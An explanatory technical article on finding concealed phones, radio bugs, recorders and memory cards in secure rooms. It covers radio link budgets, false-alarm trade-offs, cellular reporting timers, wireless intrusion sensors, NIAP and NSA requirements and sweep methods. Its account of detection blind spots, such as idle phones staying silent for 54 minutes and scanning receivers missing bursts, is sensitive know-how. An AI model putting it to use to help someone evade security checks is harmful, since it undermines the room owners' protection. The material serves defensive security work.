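# Electronic detection of concealed devices in secure rooms

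## What can reveal a hidden electronic device?

Electronic detection of concealed devices is the use of instruments to find phones, transmitters, recorders and storage media in a secure room, where the owner bans unauthorised electronics because of what people say, show or store there. Classified offices and boardrooms are traditional examples. A newer one is the server hall that holds an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Owners rely first on a check at the door. Some also install permanent radio sensors, and some bring in specialists for a sweep, a time-limited search with instruments and by hand. The equipment varies widely, but it all relies on a few physical effects, which largely determine what it can find.

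A meeting room might contain four unauthorised objects: a phone, a radio bug (a microphone wired to a small transmitter), a running voice recorder and a fingernail-sized memory card. The recorder stores sound in its own memory and sends nothing by radio. The card does nothing until someone puts it into a reader.

### Four signs

The phone and the bug are designed to transmit radio-frequency (RF) signals, here between roughly 10 MHz and 10 GHz. These signals are strong enough to reach a receiver outside the room, so a receiver inside can easily pick them up, but only while the device is transmitting. According to CJTEC's *Detecting and Managing Cell Phone Contraband*, a technology brief for American prison managers, handheld radio detectors miss a phone that is off and cannot find a SIM card that is not in a phone.

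Every running circuit also leaks some unintended radio energy. Changing currents produce electromagnetic waves, and digital electronics run largely on such currents. Regulators limit these emissions and manufacturers try to reduce them, but *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2019) notes that nobody can avoid them entirely. *SpyDir* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in a hidden camera. An internal clock drives the processor and memory, and the circuit board's wiring acts as a set of small antennas. Because the clock signal is close to a square wave, its energy appears at many harmonics (whole multiples of the clock frequency), and the spacing between them gives the clock frequency. Voice recorders also leak, but very little. *To See or Not to See* (Feng and Sehatbakhsh, 2025), a survey of device detection, lists one method for recorders that works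 at 0.2 m.

An operator can also send a signal at an object and measure what comes back. The best-known instrument for this is the nonlinear junction detector (NLJD), which transmits at one frequency and picks up the harmonics that semiconductors return. Crypto Museum's *TSCM* explains that it works whether or not the device has power. Some research systems combine this approach with the search for unintended emissions. Feng and Sehatbakhsh describe one called EarFisher, which sends bait traffic over the air. A laptop that is eavesdropping on the wireless network stores the traffic in memory, and the memory then emits a signal that a receiver can pick up from up to 30 m away. This method can't detect the voice recorder, which has no radio to receive the traffic.

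Metal, heat and camera lenses can also reveal a hidden device. According to CJTEC, a handheld metal detector works over several inches. A ferromagnetic detector registers the small disturbance that passing iron or nickel causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Thermal cameras can show the warm spot over a working spy camera from several metres, although Chen and colleagues note that low-power devices produce very little heat. A camera lens reflects light back towards a lamp or laser. A person can also find a device by searching the room, including inside drawers.

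The table shows how the four signs apply to each of the four objects. "Off" means that no circuit in the object has power. A phone shut down from the menu may still have some powered circuits. For the memory card, "on" means that a card reader is using it.

| Object and state | Deliberate transmission | Unintended emissions | Response to a signal sent at it | Physical traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
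| Phone, on | Yes, when it contacts a network or another device | Yes | Yes | Metal, heat, lens, the object |
| Phone, off | No | No | Yes | Metal, lens, the object |
| Radio bug, on | Yes, while it sends | Yes | Yes | Metal, some heat, the object |
| Radio bug, off | No | No | Yes | Metal, the object |
| Voice recorder, on | No | Yes, very weak | Yes | Metal, little heat, the object |
| Voice recorder, off | No | No | Yes | Metal, the object |
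| Memory card, on | No | Weak, mixed with those of its reader | Yes | A little metal, the object |
| Memory card, off | No | No | Yes, from a very small circuit | A little metal, the object |

"Yes" in the table means only that the effect exists. Determining whether an instrument can detect it from across the room requires a calculation.

### Range as a budget

To estimate the range at which a receiver can detect a device, radio engineers start with the power the device emits, subtract the loss over distance, and compare the result with the noise in the receiver. They work in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so that multiplying and dividing become adding and subtracting. The unit dBm gives power relative to one milliwatt, so a phone that transmits 100 mW emits 20 dBm.

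The loss depends on distance and on frequency, the number of wave cycles per second. Frequency fixes the wavelength: at 1 GHz, close to several bands that phones use, a wave is 30 cm long. For a transmitter and receiver in empty space, with simple antennas that favour no direction, ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024), a recommendation of the UN agency for telecommunications, gives the loss as

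$$L = 32.4 + 20\log_{10} f + 20\log_{10} d,$$

with *f* in megahertz and *d* in kilometres. At 1,000 MHz and 10 m this comes to 32.4 + 60 − 40 = 52.4 dB. The phone's 20 dBm arrives as −32.4 dBm, a bit more than half a microwatt.

A receiver's noise floor is the background power that a signal must exceed to be noticed, unless the operator averages the noise away. At room temperature, heat alone contributes −174 dBm per hertz of bandwidth, so a receiver with a wider bandwidth picks up more noise. The receiver's circuits add a few decibels more, called the noise figure. *Receiver noise floor* (2026), from CEPT, the European body that coordinates radio regulators, gives the example of a receiver with 5 MHz of bandwidth and a noise figure of 9 dB, which has a floor of −98 dBm. The signal from the phone at 10 m is about 66 dB above that, or nearly four million times the power.

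Now take a leak of one nanowatt, an assumed value, chosen because it is a hundred million times weaker than the phone.

| | Phone, 100 mW | Leak, 1 nW | Leak, 1 nW, narrow receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power emitted | 20 dBm | −60 dBm | −60 dBm |
| Loss over 10 m at 1 GHz | 52.4 dB | 52.4 dB | 52.4 dB |
| Power received | −32.4 dBm | −112.4 dBm | −112.4 dBm |
| Receiver bandwidth | 5 MHz | 5 MHz | 1 kHz |
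| Noise floor | −98 dBm | −98 dBm | −135 dBm |
| Signal above the floor | 65.6 dB | −14.4 dB | 22.6 dB |

Noise hides the leak in the wide receiver, but the narrow receiver recovers it if the leak sits in a single narrow line. The narrow receiver must also be tuned to the right frequency, and a 1 kHz window has a million possible positions in 1 GHz of spectrum. Chen and colleagues stress that clock emissions spread over many harmonics, each with only part of the energy.

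Measuring for longer can make up for some of the missing power. According to *Detection Theory*, a US Air Force Academy course text on radar, combining 100 measurements with their phases aligned improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB. Combining only the magnitudes improves it by about 10 dB. Aligning the phases requires some knowledge of the waveform, which a searcher seldom has for an unknown device, so Chen and colleagues average without phase. They also found that the noise was correlated across the antennas of their array, which spoils the averaging, so they offset the signals in time to break the correlation. With that correction, they report an effective range of up to 3.6 m for hidden cameras, which covers a small office reasonably well but falls well short of a hall.

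The ITU formula does not apply in the near field, the region close to the source where most of the energy passes back and forth between the source and its surroundings instead of travelling away. For a small source, this region extends to about a sixth of a wavelength, or 5 cm at 1 GHz. Deep inside it, the strongest part of the field falls with the cube of distance, so halving the distance strengthens the signal by 18 dB, compared with 6 dB farther out. Many laboratory methods for reading a chip's emissions therefore use a probe held almost against the chip and have very short ranges.

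A signal that an operator sends at an object weakens on the way there and again on the way back. In the ITU's radar formula, the loss grows with 40 log *d*, compared with 20 log *d* in its one-way formula. At 1 GHz, the loss for an object 10 m away with a radar cross-section of 100 square centimetres is 103.4 dB, about 51 dB more than for the one-way trip. Moving from 10 m to 1 m reduces the loss by 40 dB. Harmonics from semiconductors fade even faster with distance than plain echoes, so the operator of a nonlinear junction detector (NLJD) works close to the wall or the furniture.

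### Detection probability and false alarms

An instrument raises an alarm when its power reading exceeds a threshold. Two numbers describe how well this works, and the threshold controls both. The detection probability is the share of real devices that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the rate of alarms when no banned device is present.

A hypothetical sensor takes one reading a second. With no device present, the readings follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. A banned device shifts the whole curve up by three units.

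| Alarm threshold | Detection probability per reading | False alarm probability per reading | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 50% | 0.13% | about 5 |
| 2 units | 84% | 2.3% | about 80 |
| 1 unit | 98% | 16% | about 570 |

Lowering the threshold from three units to one nearly doubles the detection probability but multiplies the false alarms by more than a hundred, to 570 an hour, which is more than any guard will answer. A stronger signal is a better solution. If the device shifted the curve by six units, a threshold of three would detect it 99.9% of the time, still with five false alarms an hour. An operator can strengthen the signal by moving closer or using a better antenna. Averaging for longer has much the same effect because it reduces the scatter of the noise.

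According to the USAFA text, a steady signal must be roughly 13 dB above the noise to be detected 90% of the time with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. A signal that fluctuates from one measurement to the next needs about 21 dB. The phone at 10 m easily exceeds both thresholds, and in empty space its signal would still be 13 dB above the noise at about 4 km. Walls and people reduce that range severely, but enough remains that a sensor in the secure room will also pick up unwanted signals from phones in the corridor and the street.

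At one reading a second, a false alarm probability of one in a million produces a false alarm about every eleven or twelve days. A sensor that checks 1,000 channels every second, each with the same setting, would produce one about every 17 minutes. *A Survey of Wideband Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio Networks (2020)*, which concerns radios that search for free channels, treats each band as having its own threshold and its own pair of probabilities, and finds no single measure of performance that suits every case. A detection probability gives little indication of how an instrument will perform in use unless it is quoted with its false alarm rate and the number of channels and hours behind it.

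### Why a room in use is harder than a door

At a doorway, the guard examines one person or bag at a time. Any device being carried has to pass within range of the sensor, and the background changes little between visitors. It hardly matters whether the device is on. A transmission X-ray machine, for example, can image a phone in either state.

None of this applies once the device is inside the room. It may have been there since construction or only since that morning. Because its position is unknown, the searcher must either work at long range, with the losses described above, or bring an instrument close to every surface in turn, which takes hours.

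Permitted equipment is a larger difficulty than the thermal noise in the examples above. A wall screen, a conference telephone and a dozen laptops all emit clock harmonics, return a response to an NLJD, contain metal and run warm, so most false alarms in an occupied room come from permitted electronics. CJTEC cites a 2016 field assessment of handheld detectors in which ferromagnetic instruments had false positive rates of 38% for authorised electronics and 76% for non-electronic items. Radio detectors in the same assessment gave no false positives, but they could locate a phone only while it was placing a call. CJTEC considers ferromagnetic detectors best suited to searching people, because iron and steel in the surroundings set them off.

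Permitted equipment can also hide a signal. A detector sets its threshold from an estimate of the noise floor, usually the average of the readings around the one under test. The course slides of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Introduction to Radar Systems* explain that a strong radar target raises this estimate, and with it the threshold, so the detector misses a weaker target nearby. A radio sensor that estimates noise from neighbouring channels has the same weakness whenever an authorised transmitter occupies one of them.

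People working in the room also complicate a search, because they move about, carry metal and need the equipment that a searcher would most like to turn off. Clearing the room for a night makes the search easier and quieter, but a search for transmissions will miss a bug that someone has switched off remotely, as they may do outside working hours. A permanent sensor on the ceiling can monitor the room for weeks to catch a single transmission, whereas a detector at the door has only seconds to check each visitor.

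## How do radio sensors find and locate a phone?

A wireless intrusion detection system (WIDS) is a permanent network of sensors that reports and locates devices such as phones. The sensors can find a phone only while it is transmitting. A phone transmits many times a second during a video call, but may send nothing to the cellular network for most of an hour when left unused on a shelf. It also has at least three separate radios, for cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and each transmits on its own schedule.

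### What a phone transmits, and when

The cellular radio is the most powerful of the three. During a call or a download, the phone transmits to the cell tower almost continuously, because even a download requires it to keep acknowledging the data it receives. Some seconds after the traffic stops, the network releases the connection and the phone becomes idle. An idle phone turns its receiver on at short intervals to check for incoming calls or data, but it transmits nothing.

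A few events interrupt this silence. When someone switches a phone on, it registers with the network. itecspec's *12.4.3 Periodic routing area updating*, an online copy of a test for 3G phones, describes an exchange in which the phone sends a request to attach, answers an authentication challenge and acknowledges the temporary identity the network assigns. Movement can also make a phone transmit. Networks group their cells into tracking areas, and a 4G phone stores a list of the areas where it is registered. According to itecspec's *5.5.3 Tracking area updating procedure (S1 mode only)*, a copy of the 4G rules, the phone sends an update when it detects an area that is not on the list. These updates seldom help to detect a phone entering a secure room, because the walk from the lobby rarely crosses into an unlisted area.

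The network also makes idle phones report periodically to check that they are still there. In 4G, a timer called T3412 controls these reports. 3GPP, the body that writes the cellular standards, sets its default at 54 minutes. The timer starts when the phone becomes idle and stops when it connects again, so it never expires on a phone in regular use. The 3G test uses the same interval. The 5G equivalent is T3512. In 3GPP's *24.501v20.0.0*, the network supervises these reports with its own timer, which is four minutes longer than the phone's by default.

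Operators can choose other values. The 2G timer, the oldest of these, can be set from 0 to 255 steps of six minutes, according to a Keysight test-equipment manual. The longest setting is therefore 25.5 hours, and zero turns the reports off. Designers who rely on the 54-minute figure should measure the intervals on local networks. Most smartphones also transmit much more often than the timers require, because mail and messaging apps keep contacting their servers. But a simple cellular bug or a phone with few apps could realistically stay silent for 54 minutes, which would make it hard to detect.

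A phone that is not connected to a Wi-Fi network searches for one by sending probe requests, short frames that prompt nearby access points to reply. It works through the channels in turn and sends probes on many of them. The interval between searches ranges from seconds to many minutes, depending on the model, the settings and whether the screen is on. Devices using Bluetooth Low Energy, the power-saving version found in watches and earphones, broadcast short packets called advertisements, often several times a second, so that other devices nearby can detect them. These signals are weak, commonly a few milliwatts or less, but a receiver in the same room picks them up easily.

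Flight mode turns off the cellular radio. It may also turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, depending on the model and the owner's last choice, but many current phones can keep one or both on. Shutting the phone down stops nearly all other transmissions. Some recent models, including many iPhones, keep a weak Bluetooth beacon running after shutdown so that the owner can find a lost phone. A Bluetooth sensor can therefore find some phones that look switched off, but a phone may still be present when the sensor detects nothing.

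| State of the phone | Cellular uplink | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth |
|---|---|---|
| In a call or moving data | Almost continuous | Usually some activity if switched on |
| Just switched on | Several short messages | Probes and advertisements |
| Idle, with coverage | One short exchange per timer period, by default 54 minutes in 4G | Occasional probes, often frequent advertisements |
| On, but no cell found | Almost nothing | As when idle |
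| Flight mode | Nothing | Depends on model and settings |
| Shut down from the menu | Nothing | A weak Bluetooth beacon on some models |

### Weak coverage and no coverage

A tower serves many phones at once and continually adjusts each phone's transmit power so that their signals arrive at manageable strengths. Suppose a phone beside a window transmits 1 mW, and its owner carries it into an inner room whose walls weaken the signal by another 20 dB. To restore the link, the phone has to transmit up to 20 dB more, or 100 mW. The extra walls lie between the phone and the tower, so a sensor in the room receives the full increase. At 10 m and 1 GHz, with the free-space loss of 52.4 dB from the earlier example, the power at the sensor rises from −52.4 to −32.4 dBm.

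A typical 4G phone can transmit at no more than about 200 mW (23 dBm), and the link starts to fail if it needs more power than that. A phone that can still receive a tower's signal but can't complete its registration will try again. In 5G, according to 3GPP, a timer with a default of 12 minutes starts after the fifth failed attempt. A phone that keeps retrying may transmit more often and at higher power than one with good coverage.

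If the walls completely block the tower's signal, the phone stops transmitting on the cellular bands. It has to receive the tower's broadcast before it may transmit, because the broadcast specifies the frequency and timing for first contact. Without the broadcast, the phone keeps searching for a tower, which involves only receiving.

Shielding a secure room therefore removes a large source of unwanted alarms by keeping out signals from phones in the street. But it also makes a phone inside harder to detect, because the phone has no network to reach with its cellular radio, the most powerful one it has, and the sensors have to rely on Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. A phone is easiest to detect by its cellular signal in a room with poor but usable coverage.

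### Energy detectors and protocol decoders

The simplest sensor, an energy detector, measures the total power in a band and raises an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold. On many cellular bands, phones and towers use separate frequencies, so power in the uplink (phone-to-tower) part comes mainly from phones. On others, including the widely used 5G bands around 3.5 GHz, phones and towers take turns on the same frequency, so the detector has to separate their signals by timing, or the tower will set off the alarm.

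Because an energy detector doesn't depend on the signal's format, it can also pick up a radio bug that follows no standard. But power alone gives very little information about the source. In free space, one phone at 3 m delivers the same power as ten identical phones at 9.5 m. The tower also adjusts each phone's transmit power, so a phone that transmits 1 mW from 1 m away looks the same as one that transmits 100 mW from 10 m. A guard who sees the reading rise can't tell whether someone has a phone at the table or a group has just arrived in the lobby.

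A protocol decoder demodulates the signal far enough to recognise it as cellular, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth traffic. For Wi-Fi, the steps are:

1. The receiver searches its samples for the preamble, a fixed pattern at the start of every frame.
2. It uses the pattern to correct for small differences between the phone's clock and its own.
3. It converts the rest of the frame into bits.
4. It recalculates the 32-bit checksum at the end of the frame and discards the frame if the result does not match. Random bits would pass this test about once in 4.3 billion tries.
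5. It reads the header, which Wi-Fi sends unencrypted, and compares the sender's address with a list of authorised devices.

A decoder's alarm is far more useful than a power reading. NIAP's *PP-Module for Wireless Intrusion Detection/Prevention System* (2026), which a US government partnership uses to certify such products, requires each alert to identify the devices involved and give the signal strength, the time, a description and a severity level. However, a decoder recognises only the formats its software covers, so a bug with its own modulation produces no valid frame and no alarm. This is a good reason to run an energy detector as well.

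Cellular signals are harder to decode than Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi frame is self-contained, so any receiver on the right channel can read its header. In 4G and 5G, the tower sends out a schedule that assigns each phone a narrow slice of frequency for about a millisecond at a time. To follow a phone, a decoder must find the tower, synchronise with it, decode the schedule, and look for the phone's signal in the assigned slot. It must do this for every cell of every operator within reach. Encryption hides the content, and the identifiers the decoder can read are mostly temporary. At best, it can show that some phone on a certain operator's network transmitted at a certain moment, with a certain strength at each sensor.

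Frequency coverage is the other difficulty. A phone searching for Wi-Fi tries the channels one after another, so a receiver that stays on a common channel will usually pick up a probe eventually. A Bluetooth Low Energy device normally repeats each advertisement on three fixed channels, so a receiver on any one of them is enough. An idle cellular phone uses only the band of its serving cell, which may be one of ten or more in use at the site, from below 700 MHz to above 3 GHz. A receiver tuned to a different band will not detect the phone.

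Classic Bluetooth, the older version that many headsets use for sound, hops among 79 channels up to 1,600 times a second, and its packets expose only part of the device's address. NIAP's optional items for products reflect this limit by including the logging of half the Bluetooth address.

Vendors such as Epiq Solutions, in *Reliably Detecting and Locating Cellular Threats*, also stress that cellular detection is difficult. Bastille claims in *Government Solutions*, a sales page, that many products sold as smartphone detectors pick up only Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and that its own system locates phones from their cellular signals alone. The first claim is at least plausible, because a product can pass the NIAP certification without a cellular receiver.

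### The chance of catching a rare burst

Many sensors save money by sharing one receiver among several bands, but the receiver can then miss a burst while it is listening to another band. For example, suppose a receiver divides its time equally among ten bands and a phone sends one short burst every 54 minutes. We assume that the burst is much shorter than each visit to a band, that the receiver recognises every burst it receives, and that its scanning order has no fixed relation to the phone's timer.

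The receiver then has a 10% chance of catching any one burst and a 90% chance of missing it. Eight bursts take 7.2 hours, roughly a working day. The chance of missing all eight is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57.$$

A phone left in the room all day could still have a 43% chance of going undetected on the cellular bands, even though every burst was strong enough to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting the phone, the receiver needs 22 bursts, which take almost 20 hours.

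Adding receivers changes this quickly. The table shows the effect of dividing the same ten bands among more receivers. Every one-hour meeting includes at least one burst, and about one in nine includes two.

| Receivers | Chance of catching one burst | Chance in a one-hour meeting | Chance over eight bursts | Time needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 57% | 19.8 hours |
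| 2 | 20% | 22% | 83% | 9.9 hours |
| 5 | 50% | 53% | 99.6% | 3.6 hours |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54 minutes |

Two or three receivers may be enough to detect a phone that stays in the room for days. Detecting a visitor's phone during a single meeting is likely only if the receivers cover nearly all the bands. One receiver wide enough to take in several bands at once can replace several narrow ones, but it also picks up more noise and more strong signals from outside.

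The 100% in the last row holds only if the receivers recognise every burst. If they recognise only 80%, ten receivers still have a more than 99.9% chance of catching at least one of eight bursts, while the single scanning receiver's chance drops from 57% to 49%.

If the scan period divides evenly into the 54 minutes between location updates, the receiver could be on the same band at every update and catch either all of them or none. Varying the scan order removes this risk. Very fast scanning helps an energy detector, because a location update is a series of short transmissions spread over a fraction of a second, and a receiver that returns to the band several times in that period has several chances to detect one. A decoder gains less from fast scanning because it needs time to synchronise with the tower and read the schedule.

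Bastille's *Why handheld and point-solution detection equipment will fail DOD and Federal WIDS* (2024), another vendor text, argues that handheld scanners provide only snapshots of radio activity. The calculation supports this, but it applies equally to a fixed sensor with one scanning receiver. Such a sensor can run 24 hours a day and still spend only 2.4 of them on each of ten bands.

### Locating the phone

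An alarm that shows only that a phone is somewhere in the building is of little use to a guard. Fixed sensors can narrow down the phone's location by comparing the strength, arrival time or arrival angle of its signal at several points.

Signal strength is the cheapest, because every receiver measures it anyway. Engineers often describe the average loss in a building as

$$P(d) = P_0 - 10\,n\log_{10} d,$$

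where *P₀* is the power received at 1 m, *d* is the distance in metres, and *n* is 2 in free space and often around 3 indoors. A single sensor cannot turn this into a distance, since it does not know *P₀*, which changes with every power command from the tower. The difference between two sensors is more useful because *P₀* cancels out.

Suppose sensors A and B are 12 m apart and A receives a phone's signal 9 dB more strongly than B does. With *n* = 3, the phone is twice as far from B as from A. If it lies on the line between the sensors, it is 4 m from A. Indoor readings easily vary by 6 dB as people move around. An error of that size in the difference shifts the estimate to 2.9 or 5.3 m, which still narrows the search to one or two desks.

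The same 9 dB also fits a phone on the far side of A, 12 m beyond it. There the 6 dB error has a much larger effect, and the estimate ranges from about 5.5 to 46 m. Choosing between the two positions requires at least one more sensor, and good accuracy requires sensors all around the area. Many systems supplement the formula with a map. Staff carry a test transmitter to known points and record what each sensor receives, and the software later looks for the closest match. Moving metal furniture, such as a cabinet, makes the map out of date.

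Wall absorption affects a signal's arrival time less than its strength. The time of transmission is unknown, but if the sensors' clocks agree, the system can compare when the signal reached each sensor. The difference in arrival time between two sensors places the phone on a curve, and curves from several pairs cross at its position. Radio waves travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 10 ns changes the calculated difference in path length by 3 m. For a phone on the line between two sensors, this shifts the estimated position by 1.5 m.

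Reflections cause larger errors. A receiver can separate an echo from the direct signal only if the echo travels far enough beyond the direct path, by roughly the speed of light divided by the signal's bandwidth. That distance is 15 m for a 20 MHz Wi-Fi signal and almost 1.7 km for a short 4G message, which may occupy only 180 kHz. In a small room, most echoes travel only a few metres farther than the direct signal, so they merge with it and distort the timing. A receiver can time a strong, clean signal much more finely than these distances imply, but such signals are rare in a room full of reflecting surfaces.

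A sensor needs two or more antennas to measure the angle at which a signal arrives. A wave from one side reaches the nearer antenna first, so the two antennas receive it at different phases. With antennas half a wavelength apart, a phone 30 degrees off the straight-ahead direction produces a phase difference of 90 degrees. Two such sensors in different places give two bearings, and the phone lies where they cross. An error of 5 degrees puts a bearing off by 0.9 m at 10 m, and by twice that at 20 m. If a cabinet blocks the direct path, the strongest wave may be one reflected off a wall, and the bearing then points at the wall. The antenna spacing also has to suit the wavelength, so it is difficult to build one array for all the cellular bands.

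All three methods need several sensors to receive the same transmission, so scanning hurts location even more than detection. If three sensors each have one receiver for the ten bands, the chance that all three catch the same burst is 0.1% when they scan independently and 10% when they scan in step. Staggering them so they always cover three different bands raises the chance that at least one catches the burst to 30%, or 94% over eight bursts, but then no burst reaches more than one receiver and the system can't locate the phone. A buyer who wants both reliable detection and location has to pay for receivers that cover the bands in parallel.

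### The wall and the changing address

The NIAP module requires a product to locate unauthorised Wi-Fi devices to within 25 feet (7.6 m). This certification threshold is a poor guide to the accuracy possible in a given building. A circle of that radius covers about 180 square metres, more than most meeting rooms, so a system that only just meets the requirement often can't determine whether a phone is on the table or in the office next door.

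Sensors on both sides of a wall can help the system tell which side a phone is on, even when its estimate of distance is poor. If the wall weakens signals by 10 dB, the signal from a phone in the corridor will usually be much stronger at the corridor sensor than at those inside the room. Shielding increases this difference. The same applies to floors and ceilings, which installers sometimes forget. Where neither shielding nor sensors on both sides are practical, a guard has to go and check any alarm near the wall.

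It is also hard to tell whether signals come from the same phone. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices used to send a fixed address, which let a system count them and recognise them the next day. Shops and advertisers could track people the same way, so phone makers now randomise the addresses. Many phones use temporary addresses in Wi-Fi probes and change their Bluetooth address about every 15 minutes. At that rate, one phone in a room for eight hours appears under 32 Bluetooth addresses.

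A phone that changes its address can still be detected in a room with a total ban, because any address missing from the list of authorised devices should raise an alarm. But the changes make it hard to tell whether 32 alarms came from one phone or many, or whether a phone detected yesterday has returned. Position helps to connect the alarms, since a new address that appears exactly where an old one vanished probably belongs to the same phone. Authorised devices must keep a fixed address or some other stable identifier, or they will no longer match the list.

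Software settings can weaken a Bluetooth sensor in a similar way. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth® Core 6.0 feature overview*, a receiver can filter out duplicate advertisements so that its software gets only one packet from each device. This reduces processing in ordinary products, but the software can't detect whether the device is still within range. A sensor used to locate devices needs the repeated packets because each provides a new measurement of signal strength.

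### What the NSA and NIAP require

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has an annex on wireless intrusion detection and prevention in its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, under which agencies use commercial products to protect classified data. Version 1.0, from 2021, required Wi-Fi monitoring and left other protocols optional. The NSA announced version 2.0.0, dated 5 March 2024, on 23 April. The NSA's *Capability Package & Annex Schedule* describes the main change as expanded requirements for extended detection of cellular, classic Bluetooth, Bluetooth Low Energy and building automation protocols. It does not mark any of these additions as mandatory.

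Version 2.0.0 is still current. NSA's list of approved documents, *Capability Packages*, includes revisions of other packages from March 2026 but no newer version of this annex. The list also shows that the annex applies only to classified Wi-Fi networks on a campus and to mobile access over private government wireless networks. The annex does not automatically cover a secure room with no wireless network of its own, but the room's owner may have other obligations, such as those in the June 2023 Pentagon memo that Military Embedded Systems' *New security standards for electronic device detection* (2024) describes.

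The annex explains how a site should deploy and manage a system. The NIAP module specifies what a product must do to be certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its version 3.0, from January 2026, clearly separates mandatory requirements from the rest.

| Capability | Status in the NIAP module |
|---|---|
| Monitor Wi-Fi at 2.4 and 5 GHz | Mandatory |
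| Monitor Wi-Fi at 6 GHz | Vendor's choice |
| Detect Wi-Fi devices that are not on the authorised list | Mandatory |
| Locate unauthorised Wi-Fi devices to within 25 feet | Mandatory |
| Use sensors that never transmit, or whose transmitter staff can disable | Mandatory |
| Monitor all Wi-Fi channels at the same time | Vendor's choice |
| Detect classic Bluetooth and Bluetooth Low Energy | Optional |
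| Detect 3G, 4G, and low- and mid-band 5G phones | Optional |
| Detect devices in other radio bands | Optional |
| Provide a dedicated sensor for spectrum analysis | Optional |
| Detect one address in two distant places at once | Objective: desirable, but not required |

Vendors can choose which optional items to include. The Bluetooth options include location to within 25 feet. The cellular options also include location but don't specify a distance, so two certified products that both claim to locate phones may differ greatly in accuracy. The list of cellular technologies also omits 2G, which some countries still use, and high-band 5G, whose signals barely pass through walls.

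Even the mandatory Wi-Fi monitoring may work by scanning channels in turn rather than covering them all at once. For products that scan, NIAP requires only that administrators can set how long a sensor stays on each channel. A Pentagon instruction that Bastille quotes on its sales page requires Wi-Fi scanning 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with the ability to locate devices. A scanning receiver that runs constantly could meet that wording and still miss most of what happens on any one channel.

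Certification alone therefore doesn't show that a system can find a phone by its cellular signal. The buyer has to check for the cellular requirements in the security target, the document in which the vendor states which requirements the product meets. The buyer also has to test the product with a real phone to learn how many bands it receives at once and how large its location error is in the buyer's own building.

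## How does a sweep find a hidden transmitter?

A radio bug with its own signal format, or one that sends its signal along the mains wiring, may never set off a permanent sensor. To look for these bugs, the owner of a secure room brings in a team to sweep it. The team stays only hours or days, but it can hold an antenna against a wall socket, take the socket apart, and X-ray whatever it can't open.

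### The order of work

Most teams start with the radio spectrum, because recording it is quick and doesn't warn an eavesdropper the way unscrewing the furniture does. An operator first records the spectrum outside the room, using an antenna and a spectrum analyser, which measures the power at each frequency, and then repeats the recording inside with the same antenna and settings. Walls weaken the signal from a distant broadcast station, so it is usually weaker inside, while the signal from a transmitter in the room is stronger there.

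In the table's example, the bug transmits 10 mW at 100 MHz, 3 m from the inside antenna and 30 m from the outside one. The access point transmits 100 mW at 2.4 GHz, 5 m from the inside antenna and 30 m from the outside one. The wall absorbs 10 dB, and the other losses come from the free-space formula. The station's outside level is an assumption.

| Signal | Outside | Inside | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
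| Distant FM station | −50 dBm | −60 dBm | −10 dB |
| Authorised Wi-Fi access point | −60 dBm | −34 dBm | +26 dB |
| Radio bug | −42 dBm | −12 dBm | +30 dB |

The access point stands out almost as much as the bug, so the comparison only gives the operator a list of signals to explain. An older recording of the same room can shorten the list. In *Spy vs. Spy*, Valeros and Garcia suggest recording a room for several hours when it is known to be clean and comparing later recordings with that one. If a bug was already transmitting during the first recording, its signal becomes part of the reference.

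The operator then works through the list, checking each signal against the owner's inventory and the frequencies of licensed stations nearby. The best test for an analogue bug is to make a known sound in the room and listen for it on the suspect frequency. An encrypted digital signal sounds like noise, so that test won't work and the operator has to trace the signal to its source.

To locate a transmitter, the operator walks towards it with a directional antenna, then changes to a near-field probe, a small and rather insensitive antenna that responds mainly to sources very close by. The low sensitivity is useful because a sensitive receiver overloads near a strong transmitter and shows a strong signal everywhere. Reflections slow the search, because waves bouncing off the walls reinforce and cancel each other, producing peaks about half a wavelength apart, which is 1.5 m at 100 MHz and 6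 cm at 2.4 GHz. The operator therefore has to move the antenna around a spot before relying on a high reading there.

Some bugs transmit over a building's wiring instead of through the air. Mains and telephone wires can carry signals of a few kilohertz to a few megahertz while radiating very little, so an antenna in the middle of the room may pick up nothing. The operator connects a probe to each circuit through a filter that blocks the mains frequency, and looks for signals above it. Power-line network adapters also produce such signals, so the operator has to account for them. On spare telephone or data wires, the operator also uses an audio amplifier to listen for a microphone connected without a transmitter. Crypto Museum's collection of sweep equipment includes a mains receiver, several cable checkers and a long-wave receiver that the Stasi, the East German secret police, used to find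 bugs that transmit over wiring.

The rest of the sweep works even if the bug isn't transmitting. The team goes over walls and furniture with a nonlinear junction detector (NLJD) and opens sockets, light fittings and ceiling panels by hand. A thermal camera works best when the room has been empty for a few hours with the permitted equipment off, because leftover heat hides small temperature differences. X-rays can show the inside of an object that the team can't open without damage, but someone has to put a film or digital panel behind it and know what the inside should look like. An X-ray of an identical, unmodified item is the best guide.

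### What a spectrum analyser can miss

The traditional analyser moves a narrow filter across the spectrum and plots the power that gets through at each position. The filter needs time to respond, roughly one divided by its width. A narrower filter needs more time at each position and also has more positions to visit, so the time for one pass is about

$$T = 2.5\,\frac{S}{B^2},$$

where *S* is the range of frequencies and *B* the width of the filter, both in hertz. The factor of 2.5 varies a little between instruments.

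A pass over a 1 GHz range takes a quarter of a second with a 100 kHz filter and 25 seconds with a 10 kHz filter. In a receiver with a noise figure of 10 dB, the narrower filter lowers the noise floor from −114 dBm to −124 dBm, which improves sensitivity by 10 dB.

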